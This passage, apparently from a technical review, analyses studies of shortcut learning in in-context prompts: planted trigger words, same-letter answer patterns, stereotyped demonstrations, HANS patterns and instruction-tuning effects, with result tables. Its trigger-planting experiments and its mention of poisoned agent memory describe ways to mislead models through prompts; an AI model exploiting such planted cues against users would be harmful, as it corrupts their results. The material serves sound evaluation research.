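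Using more demonstrations generally reduced the fall in accuracy, even though the trigger still appeared in those with the target label. Choosing demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary reviews did not reduce the fall, so good performance on a validation set does not indicate that a prompt is free of shortcuts.

### The claim that larger models rely on shortcuts more

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use a planted shortcut. The strongest evidence comes from SST-2 with the word trigger, where accuracy falls by 0.8 points at 2.7B parameters, 8.5 at 6.7B and 20.6 at 13B. With the sentence trigger, accuracy again falls most for the 13B model, but it falls less for the 6.7B model than for the 2.7B model.

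They tested the OPT models on four datasets with two triggers each. OPT-13B had the largest fall in six of the eight comparisons. On MR, another set of film reviews, the word trigger hurt the 1.3B model slightly more than OPT-13B. On CR with the sentence trigger, OPT-13B had the smallest fall, at 34.6 points, compared with 49 to 59 for the other models.

There is no trend among the smaller OPT models. The 6.7B model fell further than the 1.3B model in four comparisons and less far in the other four. The claim therefore depends heavily on OPT-13B, and a single model can be unusual for reasons unrelated to its size.

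The GPT-2 results are also weak evidence for the claim. With the word trigger, GPT2-large lost an average of 33.7 points and GPT2-base only 1.0, but GPT2-base was already close to guessing and had little accuracy above chance to lose. It could still follow a trigger, since the planted sentence cut its accuracy on CR from 52.4% to 9.9%. The difference between the two model families also counts against the claim, because GPT2-large is much smaller than OPT-13B but lost far more on SST-2.

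In a second task, models had to copy a particular piece of information from a text, such as the name of a film's director. A marker appeared on both sides of the right name in the demonstrations, but around an actor's name in the test text. OPT-13B lost less accuracy than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons. When the marker was a word, for example, accuracy on film questions fell by 15.6 points for the 1.3B model and 6.6 for the 13B model. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the size effect as holding for both tasks.

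### Demonstrations that all have the same answer letter

Multiple-choice prompts can contain a shortcut without any added text. If the right answer to every demonstration is A, a model can follow the rule "answer A" and ignore the question. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, tested this rule on two-option questions. They compared ordinary demonstrations with ones whose answer was always A, followed by a question whose answer was B.

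The table gives accuracy with 25 demonstrations, first for the ordinary prompt and then for the prompt in which every answer is A. MathQA tests arithmetic, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, Winogrande tests the interpretation of ambiguous sentences, and SciQ tests science.

| Model | MathQA | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28 → 24 | 92 → 90 | 86 → 78 | 100 → 100 |
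| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 6 | 92 → 62 | 50 → 28 | 96 → 90 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 50 → 28 | 94 → 92 | 82 → 82 | 92 → 94 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 86 → 92 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 94 |

The 30-point fall for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA is the clearest result, because the model could do the task with an ordinary prompt. Its fall on MathQA is just as large but harder to interpret, because both Llama 3 models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, even with ordinary demonstrations.

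Han and colleagues found that the two large models lost an average of 8.7% of their accuracy and the two small ones lost 20.8%, the opposite of the size effect that Tang and colleagues reported. These losses are relative, so a fall from 36% to 6% counts as an 83% loss. Llama 3 8B accounts for all of the small models' average loss, because the gains and losses of Qwen 1.5 7B cancel out, and within the Qwen family the larger model lost more.

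The small Qwen model's preference for certain answer labels probably hides part of the shortcut's effect. When Han and colleagues relabelled the MathQA options as C and D, with C as the answer to every demonstration, the model lost 34% of its accuracy, and with E and F it lost 41%. Its apparent resistance on MathQA was specific to the letters A and B, so comparing the Qwen models doesn't show whether larger models resist the shortcut better. Training may matter more than size, since the older Llama 2 70B was more affected than the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

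Scores fell further as the number of demonstrations grew, the opposite of what happened in the trigger experiments. One likely reason is that the answer in these prompts is always A, so each new demonstration strengthens the pattern. Asking for an explanation helped only partly. Llama 3 8B scored 18% on MathQA with explanations and 6% without.

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on 200 computer science questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They used five demonstrations whose correct answers all had the same letter, and repeated the test for each of the four letters. Accuracy changed most in the smaller models, but it also changed in the larger ones.

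#### Meaningless questions and newer models

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested 13 newer open models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, on 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question had four random answers, one of which was marked correct at random. No model can know the correct answer, so accuracy should be about 25%.

With the correct answers in random positions, every model scored about 25%. When the correct answer was in the same position in the five demonstrations and the test question, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. A fixed preference for one letter can't explain this, because a model that always chose the same letter would score 100% when the correct answer was in that position and 0% when it was in any of the other three, for an average of 25%.

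gpt-oss-20b openly referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B also scored consistently above 50% but did not mention them, so reading a model's reasoning will not always reveal the shortcut.

These scores show that the models can detect and use a pattern of letters. They don't show that the models would prefer the pattern to their own knowledge, because the questions are meaningless and the models have no relevant knowledge to use. Following the earlier answers is arguably sensible in that case. Unlike in Han and colleagues' test, the pattern always leads to the right answer. The models had at most about 32 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

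Nowak and colleagues removed much of the effect by replacing the letters with dashes and asking models to write out the full answer. This format brought eight of the 13 models to an average of about 25% on the meaningless questions, but Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b stayed well above that level.

The new format also made accuracy on CommonsenseQA less dependent on the position of the right answer for 12 of the 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, it made almost no difference on average. The researchers moved the right answers in the demonstrations and the test questions at the same time, so neither result separates the effect of the pattern in the demonstrations from any preference a model has for certain positions.

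### Stereotypes in the demonstrations

Other experiments plant a shortcut by choosing which real examples go into the prompt. Si and colleagues did this with WinoBias, in which a model must work out who a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The manager phoned the secretary because he needed the file", the stereotype that managers are men points to the right answer, the manager. If "he" becomes "she", the right answer is the same, but the stereotype points to the secretary.

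The researchers put 16 demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt and varied how many confirmed or broke the stereotype. The table shows results on sentences like the one above, which require some knowledge of the world.

| Demonstrations | Stereotype-confirming test items | Stereotype-breaking test items | Subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, shuffled | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| All stereotype-confirming | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
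| All stereotype-breaking | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |
| Balanced, confirming examples last | 89.5 | 76.3 | 13.2 |
| Balanced, breaking examples last | 94.2 | 73.2 | 21.0 |

Changing the demonstrations while keeping the model fixed moved the gap by 81 points. A subset gap measured with one prompt therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Demonstrations that confirmed the stereotype widened the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on items that contradict it, by 39 points.

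The results from the stereotype-breaking prompt are harder to interpret. If GPT-3 had reversed the stereotype, its accuracy on stereotype-breaking items should have risen, but it stayed at about 81%. On a second group of sentences, where grammar alone determines the answer, the same prompt lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 51.1% even on stereotype-breaking items. The negative gap therefore seems to come partly from a broader confusion about the task.

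The gap rose to 21.0 points when the stereotype-breaking examples came last, although that order might be expected to reduce it. Si and colleagues recommend a balanced, shuffled prompt, which gave the smallest gap here.

BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, gives a clearer case of a model learning something other than the planted bias. Its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information, so the right answer is a neutral one such as "Cannot be determined". Si and colleagues wrote prompts in which all eight demonstrations were ambiguous questions with stereotyped answers, and others in which all eight answers went against the stereotype. They used a bias score where 0 means no bias and 100 means the model always follows the stereotype.

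The stereotyped prompt gave a bias score of 24.7 and the opposite prompt gave 23.6. If GPT-3 had learned the direction of the bias, the second score should have been far lower, probably negative. With either prompt, it chose the neutral answer to fewer than 3% of the ambiguous questions. Both prompts probably taught it to always name a group, and its own stereotypes then influenced which one it named.

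Demonstrations with only neutral answers had the opposite effect. GPT-3 then got 99.9% of the ambiguous questions right but only 13.2% of the questions that had an answer.

### HANS patterns in the demonstrations

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted sentence patterns from HANS in prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One pattern puts the hypothesis after a verb such as "knew" or "believed". "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted".

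For each of six patterns, one set of prompts linked the pattern to "entailment". In each prompt, eight demonstrations were entailed pairs with the pattern, and the other eight were non-entailed pairs from SNLI, which generally lack it. Another set of prompts linked the pattern to "non-entailment" in the same way. The test items all had the pattern, and half were entailed.

The table shows the size of the accuracy gap between entailed and non-entailed items, in percentage points. The original figures leave out the sign, so they don't show which group had higher accuracy.

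| Pattern | GPT-3.5, no demonstrations | Linked to entailment | Linked to non-entailment | GPT-4, no demonstrations | Linked to entailment | Linked to non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clause (overlap) | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative clause (subsequence) | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
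| "Knew" or "believed" | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

The planted pattern widened the gap in six of 12 cases for GPT-3.5 but only two of 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gap shrank in eight cases, so demonstrations with a misleading pattern often helped it. These demonstrations still show what the task is, and that benefit can outweigh the harm from the pattern.

In the "knew" or "believed" row, linking the pattern to "entailment" widened GPT-3.5's gap and narrowed GPT-4's, while linking it to "non-entailment" did the reverse. GPT-3.5 therefore probably already leaned towards "entailment" on these sentences, and GPT-4 towards "non-entailment". A planted pattern can offset an existing tendency, so a small gap can result from two biases cancelling out. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59% to 78% in this way, while GPT-4's fell from 58% to 51%.

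Wang and colleagues compared the planted prompts with a prompt that had no demonstrations, so the comparison mixes the effect of the pattern with the general effect of seeing examples. A prompt with 16 demonstrations of the same pattern, half of them entailed, would separate the two. The demonstrations with the planted label also all came from HANS, while all the others came from SNLI, so a model could learn to associate the label with HANS's simple template sentences, whether or not they contain the pattern.

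GPT-4 resisted shortcuts better than GPT-3.5 in some tests, but when Wang and colleagues used deliberately wrong labels to link a trigger to "positive", it usually followed the trigger more often. They attribute this to GPT-4's greater ability to follow patterns. Whether a more capable model resists shortcuts better seems to depend on whether the demonstrations are consistent with the correct rule.

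### Topics as shortcuts, with prompting and fine-tuning compared

A shortcut can also depend on the topic of a text. If most restaurant reviews that mention food are positive, a model may learn to associate food with "positive" and apply that association to a new review that uses different words for food. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of shortcut with prompting and fine-tuning.

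Their measure, Bias@C, compares texts with the same label. For positive reviews, they subtract accuracy on those that don't mention food from accuracy on those that do. They do the same for negative reviews, then subtract the second difference from the first:

Bias@C = (difference for positive reviews) − (difference for negative reviews)

Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews that mention food and 90% of those that don't, a difference of 5 points. For negative reviews, the figures are 85% and 92%, a difference of −7 points. Bias@C is then 12 points, which suggests that mentioning food pushes the model towards "positive". A model that calls every review positive scores zero, so a constant label preference doesn't distort Bias@C as it does the ordinary subset gap.

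Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with eight demonstrations. In the biased prompts, the four demonstrations that mentioned the topic had one label, and the four that did not had the other. In the balanced prompts, the topic did not predict the label. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on either the original data or a biased version in which every text on the topic had the same kind of label.

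Across 12 combinations of topic and review dataset, the biased training data changed DistilBERT's Bias@C by an average of 6.9 points, ignoring direction, while the biased prompts changed GPT-3.5's by 1.6. For food in one set of restaurant reviews, DistilBERT's Bias@C rose from −0.7 to 14.9 and GPT-3.5's from 0.7 to 3.2.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are not enough to form a strong association. But model size and the number of examples changed along with the method, as they did in the comparisons of GPT-3 with BERT.

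Some large biases also remained with balanced prompts. GPT-3.5's Bias@C for style in shoe reviews was 11.6 points with balanced demonstrations and 12.6 with biased ones. Most of that bias must come from something other than the planted pattern, such as pretraining or differences between the reviews.

### How often ordinary prompts contain a usable cue

Planting a cue gives good evidence of cause and effect, because the researcher adds the cue and changes as little else as possible. It can't show how often equally strong cues occur in unmodified prompts.

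Accidental patterns are common in short prompts. Suppose an irrelevant feature occurs in half of all texts, whatever their label. With two positive and two negative demonstrations, the chance that the feature appears in every demonstration with one label and none with the other is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With 16 demonstrations, the chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about one in 33,000. A text has many such features, so a prompt with four demonstrations will usually contain several that match the labels perfectly by accident, while a longer prompt will contain few.

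Any word that occurs in only one demonstration appears with only one label, so nearly every prompt contains many possible shortcuts. OPT-13B still scores 96% on SST-2 with ordinary prompts, which suggests that a single appearance is not always enough to create a strong shortcut, although the experiment with one trigger in eight demonstrations might suggest otherwise. Planted triggers probably work partly because they are out of place and always appear next to the label, so a word that happens to occur with only one label is likely to do much less harm.

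Some natural cues are more systematic. Zhou and colleagues found that most texts were positive in ten of their 12 combinations of topic and dataset, so randomly drawn demonstrations will tend to repeat that pattern. Answer letters can also be uneven by chance, although a prompt writer can easily balance them.

Shortcuts can also enter a prompt through the memory of an AI agent that stores past observations and retrieves them for later tasks, because people might not check those records for misleading patterns. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested such memory systems on four datasets. Memory consistently improved the agents' reasoning, but when it contained spurious patterns, it also made the agents more likely to act on them. A single misleading retrieval could affect later decisions.

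## Examples that fit two rules equally well

The examples in a short prompt usually fit more than one rule. In the experiments with planted triggers, the demonstrations fitted both "label by sentiment" and "label by the trigger", although nobody would want a model to follow the trigger. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used pairs of rules, either of which a user could plausibly have meant, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They measured feature preference, meaning which of two equally predictive cues a model follows when the cues disagree.

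### Accuracy on each rule

One prompt contains positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. It has no instruction, so 1 could mean "positive" or "film". The test uses positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, on which the two rules give different answers.

| Review | Use | Sentiment rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film review | Demonstration | 1 | 1 |
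| Negative restaurant review | Demonstration | 0 | 0 |
| Positive restaurant review | Test | 1 | 0 |
| Negative film review | Test | 0 | 1 |

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight with each label, in random order. The researchers tested 1,200 examples, half of each test type, and averaged the results over three random draws of demonstrations. They computed the same score for both rules:

Accuracy on a rule = test examples where the model's answer matches the rule ÷ all test examples

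Suppose a model labels 450 of the 600 positive restaurant reviews as 1 and 450 of the 600 negative film reviews as 0. It matches the sentiment rule on 900 of the 1,200 examples and the topic rule on the other 300, so its accuracy is 0.75 on sentiment and 0.25 on topic. The two accuracies always sum to 1 because there are only two labels and the rules disagree on every test example, so any answer matches exactly one rule.

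A model that answers 1 to everything matches the sentiment rule on all the restaurant reviews and the topic rule on all the film reviews, so it scores 50% on each rule. A preference for one label therefore can't create a false preference for one feature, although it can hide a real one. A score of 50% is hard to interpret because guessing also produces it.

If sentiment is the intended rule, every test example here is shortcut-countered. There are no shortcut-supported examples to compare them with, so the test doesn't give a subset gap. It also doesn't measure a loss of skill, because a model that labels a positive restaurant review 0 may still recognise that the review is positive, and the prompt is consistent with that label.

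Skill still matters in one way, because a model can't follow a rule it can't apply. A model that is bad at judging entailment may follow word overlap because overlap is the only pattern it can use.

### What the two GPT-3 models followed

Si, Friedman and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3. The original, davinci, had only been pretrained, while the later text-davinci-002 was trained to follow instructions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the intended rule. Accuracy on the competing cue is 100 minus this figure.

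| Intended rule | Competing cue | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length of the review | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Length of the hypothesis | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Entailment | Negation in the hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
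| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Yes/no answer | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Yes/no answer | First word of the question | 39.8 | 79.7 |

Both models almost always followed sentiment rather than surface cues such as punctuation and length. The instruction-tuned model also strongly preferred sentiment to topic, as in the film and restaurant example, but the base model's preference was weak.

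On the sentence-pair tasks, the base model tended to follow the competing cue, while the instruction-tuned model tended to follow the intended rule. The base model's average on NLI makes its reliance on surface cues look more general than it was, because it followed genre far more than any other cue, and genre is a matter of content. It slightly preferred entailment to negation and had no clear preference between entailment and length. The surface cue it followed most clearly was word overlap, on 69.5% of the NLI test pairs.

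On a fourth task, detecting toxic comments, both models averaged about 46% on the intended rule, but the base model followed capital letters over toxicity on 67.6% of the test comments.

The choice of digits may have made the models more likely to follow the intended rules. The label 1 always stood for "positive", "entailed", "toxic" or "yes", which is how people usually code such data. Swapping the digits would show how much of the preference for sentiment comes from that convention.

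Models can also favour one feature over another when neither is the obvious task. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on descriptions made of colour and shape words, with nonsense words as labels. The model tended to generalise by colour rather than shape.

#### Length as a cue on harder tasks

GPT-3 didn't rely on length when sentiment also explained the labels, but other models do on harder tasks. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, filled prompts with the shortest examples of one class and the longest of the other, so that both length and the real task explained the labels. On HANS and PAWS, models including Llama 3 8B were less accurate on test items whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations of their class.

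The effect generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and usually grew with more. On HANS, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to produce it. The preference for sentiment over length therefore doesn't show a general resistance to length cues.

#### The same design with grammar

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of ambiguity to test grammar. The models turned statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "have", to the front. In all eight demonstrations, the main auxiliary was also the first one in the sentence, so the examples fit both a rule that moves the main auxiliary and a rule that moves the first. In the test sentences, the main auxiliary was not the first, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The correct question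 starts with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Have".

Models write a whole sentence in this task, so they can follow neither rule, and the accuracies for the two rules need not sum to 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore also tested new sentences for which both rules give the right answer. Most models did well on those, but their accuracy varied widely when the rules gave different answers.

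Size didn't explain the differences between models. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on code, did significantly better at forming questions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Models trained on more code generally did better, perhaps because code, like sentences, has nested structure. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

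### Steering a model towards one rule

Si, Friedman and colleagues then tried four ways of telling the models which rule they meant.

- Meaningful label words replace 1 and 0 with words such as "positive" and "negative".
- An instruction at the start of the prompt describes the rule.
- An explanation before each demonstration's label states the reason for it, such as "The review has a positive sentiment."
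- Disambiguating examples replace half of the demonstrations with ones where the two rules disagree and the label follows the chosen rule.

The table shows the starting accuracy on the chosen rule and the change in percentage points from each method.

| Change to the prompt | Base, towards intended rule | Instruction-tuned, towards intended rule | Base, towards competing cue | Instruction-tuned, towards competing cue |
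|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The starting accuracies for the two directions don't sum to 100 because the averages towards the intended rule leave out sentiment, where there was almost no room for improvement.

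Instructions hardly affected the base model but were the best way to steer the instruction-tuned model towards the intended rule. Explanations worked best for the base model, but even with them it reached only 53.9%. It stopped favouring the competing cue without clearly adopting the intended rule, and some of its answers may have been guesses.

Disambiguating examples had a surprisingly limited effect. With eight of the 16 demonstrations replaced, the intended rule explains all 16 labels, while the competing cue explains only eight, which is no better than chance. A method that learned only from the demonstrations should therefore drop the cue, but the instruction-tuned model still followed it on about 31% of the test examples and the base model on about 48%.

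Newer and larger models also benefit from clearer examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with ones that fit only one rule, using the same test questions for both types of demonstration. The models had 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was consistently higher with the unambiguous demonstrations, and the difference generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight.

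### Why some preferences resist correction

Si, Friedman and colleagues concluded that these methods work best when a model has no strong preference or already prefers the intended rule. Their results for individual cues suggest that the kind of cue matters at least as much. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model followed a competing cue when the researchers tried to steer it towards that cue.

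| Competing cue | Start | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant, against sentiment | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Final punctuation, against sentiment | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Genre, against entailment | 34.1 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Word overlap, against entailment | 39.2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

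The model initially strongly preferred sentiment over both topic and punctuation. Three of the four methods made it follow topic almost perfectly, while disambiguating examples had almost no effect on its use of punctuation. Its initial preferences for genre and word overlap were also similar, but the methods worked well only for genre. The strength of the original preference can't explain these differences.

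One possible explanation is that some cues are harder for the model to recognise, as Si, Friedman and colleagues suggest for word overlap. Another is that demonstrations mainly help a model identify a task it has already learned. Reviews on the web are often sorted by sentiment or subject, and rarely by their last punctuation mark. A model that uses demonstrations this way would settle on a familiar task even when the labels contradict it.

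*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) provides evidence for this second explanation. Krishna Kumar reversed the meanings of the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews, for example, were labeled negative. Models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned the reversed task, scoring exactly zero on the measure of correct answers under the reversed meanings. They followed the prompt more closely only by becoming less accurate. Krishna Kumar concluded that demonstrations mostly adjust how a model applies label meanings it learned in pretraining.

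This limit may not hold for larger models. Si, Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ability to override familiar label meanings emerged as models got larger. Reversing a familiar label is also harder than choosing between two rules for the digits 1 and 0.

Some learned preferences are easier to change. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which length predicted the label, then prompted it with 16 demonstrations that had the opposite pattern. The demonstrations counteracted the length bias. A preference learned from 200 examples may be much weaker than one learned in pretraining.

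### Preferences from pretraining

Pretraining can produce a shortcut based on word frequency. When McKenna and colleagues repeated their random-premise test with the names masked, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the hypothesis used a more common expression than the premise. The effect again appeared in LLaMA and PaLM, which had only been pretrained.

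The frequency cue does contain some information about meaning. "Whisper" entails "talk", and general words like "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared pairs of specific and general verbs in the dictionary database WordNet and found the general verbs about three times as frequent on average. A model can therefore gain accuracy on ordinary data by following frequency, but it will fail when the more common verb is in the premise.

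Cheng and colleagues split Levy/Holt, the NLI dataset that McKenna and colleagues used, by whether the frequency cue predicted the right answer. They then fine-tuned four models on another NLI dataset in which the same cue was strong. The scores below are areas under a curve, not accuracies.

| Model | Supported, before | Countered, before | Supported, after | Countered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
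| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The gap existed before this fine-tuning. It grew in all four models because nearly all the improvement was on pairs that the cue already supported. Llama 3 8B's score rose by 11.2 points on supported pairs and by less than 1 point on the others. Further training on a task can thus strengthen a preference that a model already has.

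### Shortcuts from instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on many labelled tasks written as prompts. Text-davinci-002 had probably been trained on similar tasks, which may be why it used entailment rather than word overlap. But the labelled data can also contain shortcuts, and the model may learn them along with the tasks.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, attribute shortcut learning to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. They argue that fine-tuning on one task links a feature to a label, while training on many tasks links a combination of task and feature to a label. For example, when a prompt looks like natural language inference (NLI) and the sentences share words, the model answers "entailment".

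They compared models with and without such training on 1,000 HANS pairs. The table shows results with 16 demonstrations, also from HANS. "None" means accuracy was no higher on entailed pairs than on non-entailed ones.

| Without instruction tuning | Accuracy | Subset gap | With instruction tuning or RLHF | Accuracy | Subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 56.7 | 1.0 | Alpaca-7B | 49.6 | 40.1 |
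| T5-XXL | 50.0 | None | Flan-T5-XXL | 75.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 63.0 | None | ChatGPT | 75.4 | 15.9 |

Most of this comparison is weak evidence for their account. The models without instruction tuning may have small gaps because they were close to guessing. Alpaca's gap could come entirely from label preference, since its figures imply that it answered "entailment" to about 70% of both entailed and non-entailed pairs.

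T5 and Flan-T5 give a better comparison when tested without demonstrations, because their accuracy was similar. T5 scored 69.5% with no gap, while Flan-T5 scored 72.6% with a gap of 54.8 points, so poor performance doesn't explain why T5 had no gap.

In Mueller and colleagues' HANS tests with eight MNLI demonstrations, PaLM scored 98% on entailed pairs and 60% on non-entailed ones, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, scored 100% and 39%. Instruction tuning therefore widened the gap from 38 points to 61. In the GPT-3.5 family, however, code-davinci-002 scored 11 points higher on entailed pairs, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it by instruction tuning, scored 19 points higher on non-entailed pairs. Text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF, scored 27 points higher on entailed pairs. The effect of instruction tuning evidently depends on the training data and method.

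#### Removing the task and label words

If a model has linked a task, a feature and a label, hiding the task or the label should weaken the shortcut. Sun and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT by removing the task description and replacing "Yes" and "No" with the meaningless labels "A4" and "B6". With 64 demonstrations, accuracy stayed at about 76%, but the subset gap fell from 24.8 points to 0.5.

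This fits their account, but a general preference for "Yes" would produce the same result, and HANS alone can't rule that out. With only four demonstrations, the change lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 58.1%.

This result is compatible with Si, Friedman and colleagues' finding that meaningful label words helped. Their demonstrations were ambiguous, so the label words supplied information that the examples lacked. Sun and colleagues' demonstrations included both entailed and non-entailed pairs with high overlap, so the examples already showed that overlap was not the rule.

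*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives further evidence that the wording of training prompts affects which shortcut a model learns. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with higher ratings, and its accuracy fell on test reviews with the opposite pattern. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy when the training prompts included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance and the test prompts omitted it. The model may have linked the shortcut to the instruction instead of to the task in general.

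#### Sentence structure tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between a prompt's grammatical structure and its subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each subject area its own sentence structure. They then tested the models on facts written in either their subject area's usual structure or another area's.

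The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 94% with the usual structure and 40% with the other. It still scored 93% when key words were replaced with their opposites and the structure stayed the same. The 1B and 7B models also lost at least 40 points when the structure changed. This is good evidence that training can create a link between subject and structure, although real data would rarely tie the two together so perfectly.

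The evidence from models as released is weaker. Shaib and colleagues took prompt templates from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection, and reworded them with synonyms. On a sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on templates they classed as familiar and 48% on the rest. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But they classed a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with the original wording. A model will usually do worse on slight rewordings of prompts it has failed, so some of the gap comes from how they formed the groups. Their explanation also requires that GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2, and they caution that they don't know whether it was.

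## Zero-shot, few-shot and step-by-step prompts compared across models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave eight models the same test items with four kinds of prompt to see how much a subset gap depends on the prompt. Their collection, Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 pairs from each of the three parts of HANS and uses 3,000 pairs from MNLI as the ordinary test set. It also contains copies of the MNLI pairs with negation words or filler phrases added, or rewritten in a biblical style.

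The zero-shot prompt gives only an instruction, and the few-shot prompt adds three random MNLI examples. The other two prompts use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. One includes no examples, and the other includes three with reasoning written by GPT-4.

### Three demonstrations and the subset gap

The table shows the subset gap on the constituent part of HANS, which tests whether a model accepts a clause as entailed just because it appears whole in the premise.

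| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Few-shot, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 68.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 30.7 | 65.4 | 16.0 | 50.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 35.2 | 22.8 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 95.1 | 80.3 | 12.2 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 42.9 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 40.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −27.1 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 49.6 |
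| ChatGLM3-6B | 64.8 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 66.8 |

Three demonstrations widened GPT-3.5's gap from 27.3 points to 87.4 and narrowed GPT-4's from 16.7 to 2.0. GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, while GPT-4's rose from 80.0% to 92.0%. On lexical overlap, the gap rose from 26.2 points to 96.4 for LLaMA2-70B but fell from 36.9 to −8.8 for LLaMA2-7B.

GPT-3.5's ordinary accuracy on MNLI rose from 56.7% to 61.7% with the demonstrations, so anyone choosing a prompt by that score would have picked the one with the far larger gap.

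GPT-4's gap on the subsequence part stayed at about 20 points with or without demonstrations, so its good result on constituents doesn't extend to all of HANS. Small differences between its scores are also unreliable. Outside the zero-shot condition, all its HANS accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that it was tested on only about 150 pairs per subset. The 95% intervals for its gaps of 2.0 and 7.3 points would then each be about ±6 points.

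### Label preference in these gaps

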